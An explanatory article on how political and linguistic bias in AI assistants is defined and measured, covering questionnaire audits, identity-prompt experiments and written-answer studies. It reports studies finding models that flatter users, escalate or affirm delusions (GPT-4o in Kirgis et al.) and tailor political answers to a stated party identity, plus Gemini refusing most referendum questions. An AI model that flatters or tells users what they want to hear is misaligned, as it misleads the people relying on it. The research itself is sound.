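# Ideological and linguistic bias in widely used AI assistants, and how its influence on users is measured

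## What bias in an AI assistant is, and how it could change opinions

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a product that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's Adam Fry in the Chinese news report *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). Users sometimes ask questions on which people disagree, such as whether abortion is wrong, which party has the better tax plan, or whether cities should cap rents.

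Researchers study both slant and influence in an assistant's answers. Slant is a measured tendency to favour one side of a contested question. Influence is a change in a user's opinion or behaviour that the answers cause. Slant is much easier to measure, but a finding of slant does not establish influence, because users may not read a slanted answer or may dismiss it.

### How an assistant is made

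Every AI assistant uses a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer first sets the weights by training the model to guess the next word in text, much of it from the public web. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early guesses are close to random, but they improve as training makes small adjustments to the weights over millions of sentences. The model ends up with patterns rather than copies of the sentences, and these patterns can include which opinions tend to appear next to which topics. Since several next words are usually plausible, the output has some randomness. The same question can therefore get different answers, so anyone testing for slant has to ask it more than once.

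A model at this stage only continues text, and developers train it further on human judgments to make it behave like an assistant. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* lists demonstrations, in which people write good answers, and preference comparisons, in which people pick the better of two answers. Usually, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer adjusts the language model toward answers with high predicted ratings. The language model also picks up the raters' tastes. If they like agreement, it can acquire sycophancy, a tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to want to hear. Developers can also reward traits they have written down in advance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude toward answers that would not identify it as either conservative or liberal.

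After training, the developer can also shape the model's answers through the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic found that system prompts can make a substantial difference to Claude's answers. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused it to bring up South African racial politics in reply to unrelated questions.

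Web search brings in outside pages, whose political slant can differ from the model's. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that the chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre. Memory carries facts about the user over from earlier chats. This makes personalization possible, meaning that the system can answer the same question differently depending on what it has stored or inferred about the person asking. ChatGPT users can open a temporary chat, which OpenAI says neither creates nor updates memories.

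All this matters for research because researchers can question ChatGPT in two ways. They can type into the app, as users do, or send questions from a program through an API (application programming interface), which is cheaper but reaches the model without some or all of the product's layers. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested whether the two methods give the same results. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model played a user with conspiratorial, delusional or pseudo-scientific ideas, and research assistants graded ChatGPT's replies. The older GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, treating delusions as true) through the API as in the app. With GPT-5, the gap was smaller and the app showed more. When the team tested the same API version two months apart, the behaviour reversed.

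There were only fourteen conversations per condition, and they were about delusion rather than party politics, so the sizes of the differences do not carry over to political slant. The change of direction is troubling because it means no fixed correction would turn an API result into a result about the app.

### Four things people call bias

Imagine that a user asks whether cities should cap rents. There are four quite different complaints one could make about the reply.

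The assistant might take a side and answer that they should. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) calls this "personal political expression", where the model presents a political opinion as its own. It is the easiest kind of bias to catch because the opinion is stated openly.

Bias is harder to notice when it lies in which facts and arguments an assistant stresses. In a Clark Center poll of economists, Aaron Edlin of Berkeley commented that a rent cap would make homes more affordable for current tenants, but that people looking for an affordable apartment would probably find fewer of them. An assistant could report only the gain or only the loss, and every sentence would be correct. Advocates make such selections openly. PERI's *National Rent Control* argues for limiting rent increases nationally to at most 3% a year, and emphasizes record rents and tenants' monthly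 budgets. AEI's *Rent control a proven way to make housing scarce and expensive* emphasizes lost supply and the better-off households in rent-controlled units. If an assistant repeats only one side's points in a neutral tone, a reader who has never seen the other side's has no way to notice the omission.

An answer can also cover both lists and avoid any verdict, yet still build in a moral assumption. Suppose it opens with "The test of a rent cap is whether it makes housing cheaper overall." This technical-sounding test gives a tenant's wish to stay in a home of twenty years no special weight against a newcomer's wish to find one, and it gives no weight in itself to an owner's claim to set the price. An answer that opens with a right to a stable home makes a different moral assumption, also before presenting any evidence.

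The last complaint is about the quality of answers in different languages, not which side they favour. Suppose one tenant asks in English and gets a full and accurate account of the local law, while her neighbour asks in Bengali and gets three vague sentences, one of them wrong. The assistant serves Bengali speakers worse. Language can also affect slant, since the English answer might favour rent caps and the Bengali one oppose them. But a gap in quality is not evidence of a gap in slant, so a study needs different measurements for each.

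### No agreed zero point

Measuring political bias requires a neutral point for comparison. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and Brookings finds no widely accepted definition of neutrality either. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no neutral point exists between left and right, since a moderate view is itself a political position, and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. A refusal to discuss rent caps would, on this view, help whoever benefits from the present law. Fisher and colleagues still hold that some answers can be less slanted than others. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they look for ways to approximate it.

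Each study has to pick a baseline, and on rents the possible baselines differ widely. One is the public's average view. Measured against the 2024 survey in Redfin's *Roughly 4 in 5 U.S. Residents Believe There Should Be Caps*, an assistant that is lukewarm about caps would count as leaning toward landlords. But public support varies with the question, the place and the year. GBH's *Poll shows more support for rent control tax cut* (2026) reports that 56% of respondents in Massachusetts supported a specific 5% cap in February 2026 and 26% opposed it.

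Using expert consensus as the standard gives nearly the opposite result, because an assistant that matched public opinion on rent control would look heavily slanted. PolicyEd's *What do economists think of rent control?* cites a 2012 panel in which 52% of economists strongly disagreed, and another 43% disagreed, that local rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. In 2024, after a poll on a proposed 5% cap, the Clark Center's *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists* described economic opinion as "mostly settled".

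Some economists dissent. *Economists clash over price controls in addressing affordability challenges* (Medill on the Hill, 2026) covers an event where Neale Mahoney of Stanford defended carefully designed, time-limited caps. Using the 2012 panel as a zero point is also a problem because its question was about the amount and quality of housing, not whether protecting sitting tenants is worth some loss of supply. Economists have no special authority over that tradeoff.

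Giving each side equal space would avoid having to choose between the public and the experts. Fisher and colleagues discuss a version called "reasonable pluralism", in which the assistant presents all reasonable views. But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, the answers get long, and a poorly supported claim can look as credible as a well supported one.

Anthropic's standard is even-handedness, meaning equal treatment of matched requests. A tester asks for an essay in favour of a rent cap, asks separately for an essay against it, and compares the help and the quality. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The tester does not need to know the right answer about rents. But a sycophantic assistant that argues eagerly for whatever each user believes could do well on this measure. Testers also learn little from two equally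 good essays about how the assistant would answer a user who has no side and simply asks whether rents should be capped.

Users' own perceptions are another possible standard for judging bias. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This measures trust, which companies care about, but a user's sense of the middle presumably depends on the user's own views.

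Personalization makes choosing a baseline even harder. Fisher and colleagues define "uniform neutrality" as $M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$, meaning that the assistant's answer $M$ to a question $x$ stays about the same whether it has information $K$ or $L$ about the user. Their "reflective neutrality" gives each user a model that shares the user's leaning. If an assistant gives a tenant and a landlord opposite answers about rent caps, each matching the user's leaning, it violates uniform neutrality but satisfies reflective neutrality.

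The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. He held that no one can satisfy all three together, and *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies this view to AI systems. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was clearly impossible. An accurate and even-handed answer about rents may still move most readers in the same direction, so influence alone does not prove slant.

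### From a slanted answer to a changed opinion

Suppose that, by some reasonable baseline, an assistant favours rent caps. This can change a Massachusetts voter's vote only if the assistant's answer to her question favours them too, she reads it, she accepts some of it, and the change in her opinion lasts until she votes.

Audits test whether answers lean by sending chosen questions to a model or an assistant and scoring the responses, often with another language model, called an LLM judge. Some audits use political questionnaires, and some use open written requests. Others run inside users' own accounts, or repeat a question in several languages. In training experiments, researchers look for the cause of a lean by changing what a model learns from and checking whether its answers shift. Neither audits nor training experiments measure users' opinions.

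Exposure refers to whether a voter receives a slanted answer, and researchers study it using usage records and user surveys. A single number can easily confuse exposure with slant. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, and it attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The total includes nonpolitical requests, such as those for recipes and spreadsheet formulas. The estimate therefore indicates how often ChatGPT's responses are slanted overall, but it is a much less useful guide to how often voters get slanted answers when they ask about a ballot measure.

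Survey experiments test acceptance. Researchers randomly assign people to read a text or talk with an assistant, then question them. Some of these people would never otherwise have asked an assistant about rents, and questioning them straight afterwards cannot show whether a change lasts. To find out, researchers must question the same people again weeks later or run a field experiment, which randomly assigns people to different conditions in their ordinary use over time. A field experiment can cover exposure, acceptance and persistence together, but if researchers find no effect, they may not be able to tell which of the three was missing.

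If most of a country consults the same AI assistant, small changes in users' opinions could add up. Newspapers are slanted too, but in different directions, whereas a single dominant assistant would push a great many people the same way. Fisher and colleagues count variety among AI systems as a form of neutrality in its own right, which a market with one dominant product cannot provide.

### Three terms from statistics

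Random assignment means that chance decides which answer each person reads. For example, a coin flip could assign each of 1,000 volunteers to read either an answer in favour of rent caps or one about gardening. Each group would have about as many tenants, landlords and existing supporters of caps as the other, so if the group that read about rent caps supports them clearly more afterwards, the answer is the likely cause. Comparing people who do and do not ask ChatGPT about rents would give much weaker evidence, because the people who ask may be tenants whose rent has just gone up.

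The standard deviation (SD) measures how far people's answers typically are from the mean. If four people rate their support for a cap from 0 to 100 and answer 35, 35, 85 and 85, the mean is 60, every answer is 25 points from it, and the SD is 25. In general, the SD is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. In this example, a text that raises average support by 5 points has an effect of 5/25 = 0.2 SD, which readers can compare with a result from a study that used a seven-point scale. In a group with an SD of only 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 SD, so the size of an effect in SDs also depends on how much the group's answers vary.

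The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a condition, including on people who never received the treatment. Suppose a researcher randomly picks 500 of 1,000 people to use a certain assistant for a month, and only 200 of the 500 ask it about politics. If those 200 shift by 5 points and the other 300 do not shift, the intent-to-treat effect is 200 × 5 / 500 = 2 points, or 0.08 SD with the spread above. Dropping the 300 would be a mistake, because the 200 chose to ask and may differ from everyone else in ways that random assignment had balanced. The researcher can instead divide the 2 points by the 40% who asked, which recovers the 5-point effect as long as the assignment did not affect the people who never asked.

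## Questionnaire audits: giving models political tests

The oldest way to audit a language model for political slant is to give it a test written for people. The researcher sends the model a fixed list of statements or questions, each with a few permitted answers, and scores the replies with the test's own rules. The result is a position on a scale, usually left to right, which the researcher can compare with the positions of other models, voters or politicians.

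The most common instrument is the Political Compass Test, a free online quiz. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people" (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives two coordinates, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian, each on a scale from −10 to +10.

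The test's scoring weights are secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) recovered them in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the scores. Only 18 propositions affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one has no effect. Switching from one extreme answer to the other on a single economic item moves a respondent by 1.11 points on average, so changing a few answers can visibly shift a model's position.

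A score near the centre may not reflect centrist views, because random answers also average out to (0, 0). The smallest model that Debevc and colleagues tested, Google's Gemma 3 1B, scored close to that point, and its individual answers leaned left or libertarian half the time, as guessing would produce. A score far from the centre may not reflect political views either. A program that always picked the first option on the standard list, regardless of the proposition, would land 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis.

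### Early results

Jochen Hartmann and two coauthors posted one of the first of these audits in January 2023. They relied mainly on Dutch and German voting advice applications, websites that match voters to parties by asking about policies. They also used the Political Compass, where ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quarter. Fabio Motoki and two coauthors compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave while impersonating party supporters. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* that the ordinary answers correlated at 0.957 with the Democratic impersonation and −0.118 with the conservative one. Motoki's team found similar tilts toward Lula in Brazil and Labour in Britain.

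David Rozado used many tests because any single one is open to criticism. His *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) covers 11 tests and 24 conversational models, most of which came out left of centre. For *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he gave each model three tests, ten times each, and got the same result on both the economic and the social axis. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, scored near the centre. This is weak evidence that the later training on human judgments causes the lean, because Rozado points out that base models often answer incoherently. Incoherent answers tend to score near the middle, as Gemma 3 1B's did.

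Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured models against real people's answers instead of a test designer's idea of left and right. They put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 American demographic groups. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderate and lower-income respondents, while those of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy respondents. One of these feedback-trained models, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for similarity to liberals and 0.661 for similarity to very conservative people, where 1 would be a perfect match. The gap is modest, and on religion the same model's answers were closer to those of conservatives.

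### Forced choices and small changes of wording

Röttger and colleagues reviewed 12 studies that had used the Political Compass on language models, ten of which had pressed the models to pick one of the test's four options. They then gave the test to ten models without this pressure. Three of the four GPT models never gave a usable answer, and the fourth gave only one. In 95 of 100 sampled unusable replies, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, and in 63 it laid out arguments for both sides. An answer that a model gives only when pressed to choose probably does not reflect its normal behaviour.

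The kind of pressure also mattered. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the instruction produced more usable answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and fewer from Meta's Llama 2 models. Both versions of GPT-4 mostly continued to give no usable answer, whichever variant was used.

Small changes of wording also moved the scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its coordinates moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). That shift is larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's website in 2020. Across ten paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, but both it and Mistral 7B, the other model in the experiment, stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant every time.

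Later work suggests that the broad direction holds when researchers average over many wordings. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models with 300 prompt versions each, varying the instructions, the order of options, the language and other features, and most of the models still scored as libertarian-left on average. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political tests to 26 models. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, cites their work for the finding that the choice of model accounts for over 90% of the variation in scores and phrasing for under 2%. This does not really contradict Röttger, because phrasing can change one model's score a lot and still account for little of the spread across 26 models with very different positions. A ranking of many models given the same test is therefore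 more reliable than a single score.

### Measuring the distance to each party

To measure how far a model's answers are from those of real voters, Santurkar and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of "moving" needed to turn one set of answers into the other. They number the ordered options 1, 2, 3 and so on, so moving a respondent from option 1 to option 3 counts as two steps. If they only counted mismatches, "a fair amount" and "not at all" would be equally far from "a great deal".

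This table shows the calculation for one item. Axios' *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017) reports that in a Pew survey that year, 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans believed that legal access to guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence. The other shares in the table are invented for the example.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A great deal | 43% | 15% |
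| 2. A fair amount | 32% | 30% |
| 3. Not too much | 15% | 30% |
| 4. Not at all | 10% | 25% |

If a model answers "a fair amount", 32% of Democrats chose the same option, 43% + 15% are one step away and 10% are two steps away. The average distance is 0.43 + 0.15 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.78 steps. The largest possible distance with four options is three steps, so dividing by 3 gives a normalized distance of 0.26. For Republicans, the average is 0.15 + 0.30 + 2 × 0.25 = 0.95 steps, or 0.32 after dividing, so the model's answer counts as slightly closer to Democrats on this item.

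If the model spreads its probability over several options, the general formula is

$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)\right|$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $F(k)$ is the share of answers at option $k$ or lower. For the model and the Democrats above, this gives |0 − 0.43| + |1 − 0.75| + |1 − 0.90| = 0.78, as before.

Changing the model's answer by one step would change which party it is closer to on this item. If it had answered "not too much", its distances would have been 0.43 to Democrats and 0.28 to Republicans. A model can also move left and still get farther from Democrats, because a single answer matches a divided group best when it sits at the group's median. Here "a great deal", the most Democratic answer available, is farther from Democrats (0.31) than "a fair amount" is (0.26).

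### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether the scores depend on who appears to be asking. In April 2026 they questioned six models through an API, without a system prompt: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. They used the 62 Political Compass items, 25 items from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and about 1,550 items from Pew's American Trends Panel, a regular survey of US adults.

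The two researchers first gave every item to every model with no introduction, which produced 9,858 responses. All six models leaned left on all three tests. On the Pew survey, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57–63% of items. The researchers then asked the 500 survey items that most divide the parties again, along with the other two tests, under six conditions that differed only in how the asker introduced themselves. This brought the total to 30,990 responses. One introduction was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat".

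In a follow-up on the 30 most divisive items, they asked each model which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" before it gave its own answer. The table shows both sets of results.

| Introduction | Items closer to Democrats (500 items, range over six models) | Model named the Democratic option as the wanted answer (30 items, average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
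| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The conservative introduction also pushed five of the six models past the midpoint of the Political Compass. On a scale from −2 to +2, DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.26 to +0.73, while GPT-4o stayed on the left at −0.50. An introduction as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share of items closer to Democrats by at most five points for any model, so the effect does not come from introductions in general. An introduction as a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, produced a smaller rightward shift.

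The main run collected only one answer per item, but Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the key conditions three more times and still found the shift to the right in every model. This is solid evidence of sycophancy toward a stated identity, at least in multiple-choice answers.

There is also some evidence of political sycophancy in free text. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on 450 policy dilemmas. They varied separately whether the model received a profile of the user's political type and whether the user argued for a side. Some models responded more to the profile and others more to the argument. Combining the two usually moved a model less than the sum of their separate effects.

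### Accommodation, a ceiling or a real lean

Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the left lean in ordinary audits is partly sycophancy, because models infer from a bare multiple-choice question that the asker leans left. When they had the models describe the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure. The models also named the Democratic option as the answer the asker wanted nearly as often with no introduction as with a progressive one. On this view, the progressive introduction changes little because the models already tailor their answers to a progressive.

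A ceiling effect could also explain this asymmetry. A model that is already closer to Democrats on three quarters of the items has much less room to move left than right. Based on the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the two shifts are roughly equal relative to the room available. The progressive introduction raised that share from 73.5% to 89%, which is 58% of the way to 100%. The conservative introduction lowered it from 73.5% to 28.5%, which is 61% of the way to zero.

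The paper's headline ratio, that rightward accommodation is eight times as large as leftward, has the same weakness. It comes from Wasserstein distances (0.081 against 0.010), and leftward movement counts only if it brings the model closer to the Democratic answers. In the gun example, a model that moves from "a fair amount" to "a great deal" would register as moving the wrong way. The ratio is also unreliable because its denominator is so close to zero. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the change in distance to Democrats under the progressive introduction was 0.000 across the six models.

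They also report that the models with the strongest default lean moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), and they take this as a sign of accommodation. But the correlation is based on only six models, and a model that starts further left must move further to reach the same conservative answer. They acknowledge that ceiling and floor effects would produce this correlation.

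A small extra experiment suggests that most people asking these questions would get the default lean. On the 30 most divisive items, Törnberg and Schimmel had the asker pose as an ordinary American, a civics student or a retiree filling in a mailed survey. Answers given to the ordinary American were 0.035 farther from the Democratic ones than the default answers were, those given to the retiree were 0.032 farther, and those given to the student were essentially the same. Answers given to a conservative Republican were 0.469 farther. If the lean appeared mainly because the models assumed the asker was a left-wing academic, the retiree should have seen much less of it.

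The models' descriptions of the default asker do not fit the sycophancy account very well either. On average, they rated this asker 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly the middle. The models did predict that the asker wanted a Democratic answer, but this finding is ambiguous because a model that favours an answer may also name it when asked what someone else wants. Asking what the retiree wants to hear would help resolve this, but the question about which answer the asker wants was asked only with the original six introductions.

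Some of the conservative shift may also be instruction-following, since "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes. The Heritage Foundation result suggests that it does not explain the whole shift, because that introduction states only an employer and a research topic.

The experiment shows convincingly that a stated party identity changes a model's answers, but it gives much weaker evidence that sycophancy produces the political lean that appears when users state no identity. One typed sentence is also a cruder cue than the stored history an assistant may have about a real user.

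### From a questionnaire to a ballot

Barmettler asked whether a model's political lean on a questionnaire also appears in its decisions about actual laws. Switzerland is a good place to check because its citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and its parties publish a recommendation on each.

Barmettler put the 75 questions from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, to 72 models. Barmettler kept the 66 models that answered enough of them and compared their answers on 67 questions with those of 184 elected members of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Their political positions were also close to one another. Neither the developer's country nor whether the model was open-source predicted a model's position.

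He then asked nine leading models about 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer only yes or no. In the main comparison, he gave each model the official summary in German. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time, which left eight models.

To compare the two instruments, Barmettler ranked the six main parties from left to right and computed, for each model, the rank correlation between a party's position and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The correlation averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. On the referendums, most models agreed most with the Centre party, which sits in the middle of the Swiss spectrum. They agreed with it 22 percentage points more than with the Social Democrats, whereas on Smartvote they had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more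 than with the Centre. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict which side it took on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the models accept progressive principles but reject specific bills that have costs. Left-wing parties tend to back change, so a model that rejects more proposals will appear closer to the centre-right without favouring right-wing policies. xAI's Grok and Mistral Large fit this explanation very well. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

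This explanation is uncertain because the main referendum condition contained only a summary, whereas the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against. If opposing arguments made models more careful, they should have been more careful on Smartvote.

The scale changed too. Smartvote has four options, and Barmettler's formula penalizes the square of the difference, so a model that answers "rather yes" to a party's "yes" still scores 94% agreement. On a referendum, the model either matches the party or does not. Barmettler argues that this cannot reverse the direction of the pattern, but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the scale from a change in behaviour. The topics and the benchmark also differed. The Smartvote comparison used individual politicians' answers, while the referendum comparison used official party recommendations.

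Memory of the results is another possible explanation for the shift to the centre. GPT-5.4 matched the actual result in 97.9% of the referendums, and news coverage of most of them was probably in its training data. Barmettler contends that memory could not explain the shift. That does not seem to follow, because if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that repeats results will look centrist. His better evidence is that models did not do significantly worse on votes held after their release. However, the two models he reports in detail had only eight such votes each, and both did slightly worse on them.

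One independent researcher conducted the study, and one-word votes are hardly more natural than multiple-choice answers. Some models even voted differently depending on the language of the ballot. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a model's position on one political test carries over to another.

### What a questionnaire score predicts

A model that scores left of centre will probably also lean left, on average, when it answers someone who states no politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to survey items with their replies in real political conversations, which three LLM judges classified as liberal or conservative. Overall, both leaned liberal. This is the best evidence that questionnaires detect a lean that also appears outside the test.

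Scores are much less reliable for single issues. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write blog posts and opinion pieces on the Political Compass propositions, still instructing them to take a clear stance. On roughly a third of the propositions, a model mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in prose, and the reverse never happened. Most changes on economic items moved from left to right, so the format can alter the direction of an answer as well as its strength. Alali and colleagues asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes and varied the framing, the arguments supplied and the language. The model's stance stayed the same across all variations in only 118 of 216 cases.

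Models' familiarity with the test may further distort scores. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models example answers from a left-wing or right-wing user and measured how far the models' own yes-or-no answers shifted to match. Newer models generally adapted as expected. But when the researchers reversed the questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most of the models tested this way shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suspect that similar questions were in the training data. If so, part of a score may reflect a question's familiar form rather than its content.

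An average can also hide opposite positions. In the real conversations that *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* examines, Grok's overall lean was moderate, but its replies were conservative on national security and liberal on social justice. The five other models were nearly unanimous in framing criminal justice and environmental policy in liberal terms. Asking an assistant about rent caps the way tenants and landlords do would reveal more about how it handles that topic than its coordinates on a political compass would.

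## Audits of written answers to political requests

People usually ask an assistant for an explanation, an essay or a social media post, rather than asking it to pick from four options. Such texts can be slanted in ways that a multiple-choice answer cannot reveal. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, point out that a model can look neutral on a left-right scale and still use tough-on-crime language when it writes about gangs. It may also refuse to write a persuasive post but agree to write a policy memo on the same issue.

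Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* that questionnaires, besides forcing a choice, allow no follow-up, so they cannot show whether the model changes its position when a user argues back.

Free text is hard to score. Researchers have asked ordinary readers to rate its slant, counted whose arguments appear, classified texts as for or against a policy, and compared the answers given to matched requests. The results depend heavily on the method. One such audit rated ChatGPT's model the most left-leaning of six, while another rated it the most neutral of six.

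### Asking readers to rate the slant

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers in pairs and rate their partisan slant, without seeing the models' names. The study collected 180,126 ratings, or 18 per person.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a larger slant than Democrats, but Democrats also perceived one in models from seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, while xAI's had the second-largest perceived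 left slant.

One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolition on the grounds that executions leave no second chance, with no mention of victims' families or deterrence. Respondents rated this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers presented more of both sides, and respondents rated them as less biased and better. These answers also used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, so some of the improvement in ratings may be due to wording rather than better coverage.

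The method's obvious weakness is that it measures perception. Andrew Hall, one of the three researchers, acknowledges that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one can seem slanted. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and Hall said in 2025 that AI could not yet predict users' perceptions accurately enough to replace the surveys.

### Counting whose arguments appear

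A cheaper method is to read each answer and note which side's arguments it contains. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports a Washington Post test of six models, run in June 2026 with the questions from Westwood's study. The models answered through an API, in at most 30 words and at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

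The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports how often chatbots gave exclusively left-leaning arguments in a test of 30 questions. ChatGPT's model did so on 80% of them, or 24 questions, although the article's opening says "nearly every question". The model gave one right-only answer, which leaves five with both sides. The left-only shares were 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which covered both sides in the other 93%. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-only answers half the time.

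Random variation does not explain these results. The Post asked every question five times and had an OpenAI model label the answers. The labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed about the same. The 30-word limit is a bigger concern, because it leaves room for perhaps two short sentences. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers.

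A blogger replicated the Post's results in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong. Given the Post's instructions, GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, again gave left-only answers about 80% of the time. The blogger then removed the restrictions step by step, without restoring earlier ones.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only |
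|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions, rerun | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions excluded | 15.8% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded, for example, the question of whether the US military should conquer new territory for resources. A model that simply says no to conquest is marked left-only, although most Republicans would agree with it.

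The system prompt also told models not to give "the essay" a title. This sentence seemed to matter more than the reading level, although the difference was within the margin of error. The reason may be that the word "essay" leads models to argue for one side. Westwood's study used the same prompt with a longer word limit, so its answers may have been somewhat more one-sided than those users ordinarily see.

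A model could list both sides' arguments every time and still always conclude in favour of the left, so the blogger had two newer models rescore the answers for their overall lean. They rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, but only 10.5% as solidly left. They rated 81.1% of Claude's answers as even-handed and 15.8% as centre-left. This is one person's analysis and it relies on LLM judges, but the drop from 80% to 34% is too large to dismiss. The Post's figure for ChatGPT mostly reflects the format, though ChatGPT probably does have a milder lean to the left.

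### Classifying stance over many tasks

Bruinsma and colleagues tested a much wider range of requests before Sweden's election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy propositions, 97 from three Swedish voting advice applications and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks, such as an analysis, a speech or an Instagram caption. They worded each request in a neutral, a supportive and an opposing version. Six models each received all 24,717 prompts once, in Swedish and through an API, and produced 148,302 responses. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified fewer than 1% of the responses as refusals and rated the rest on a five-step scale from "only pro" to "only con".

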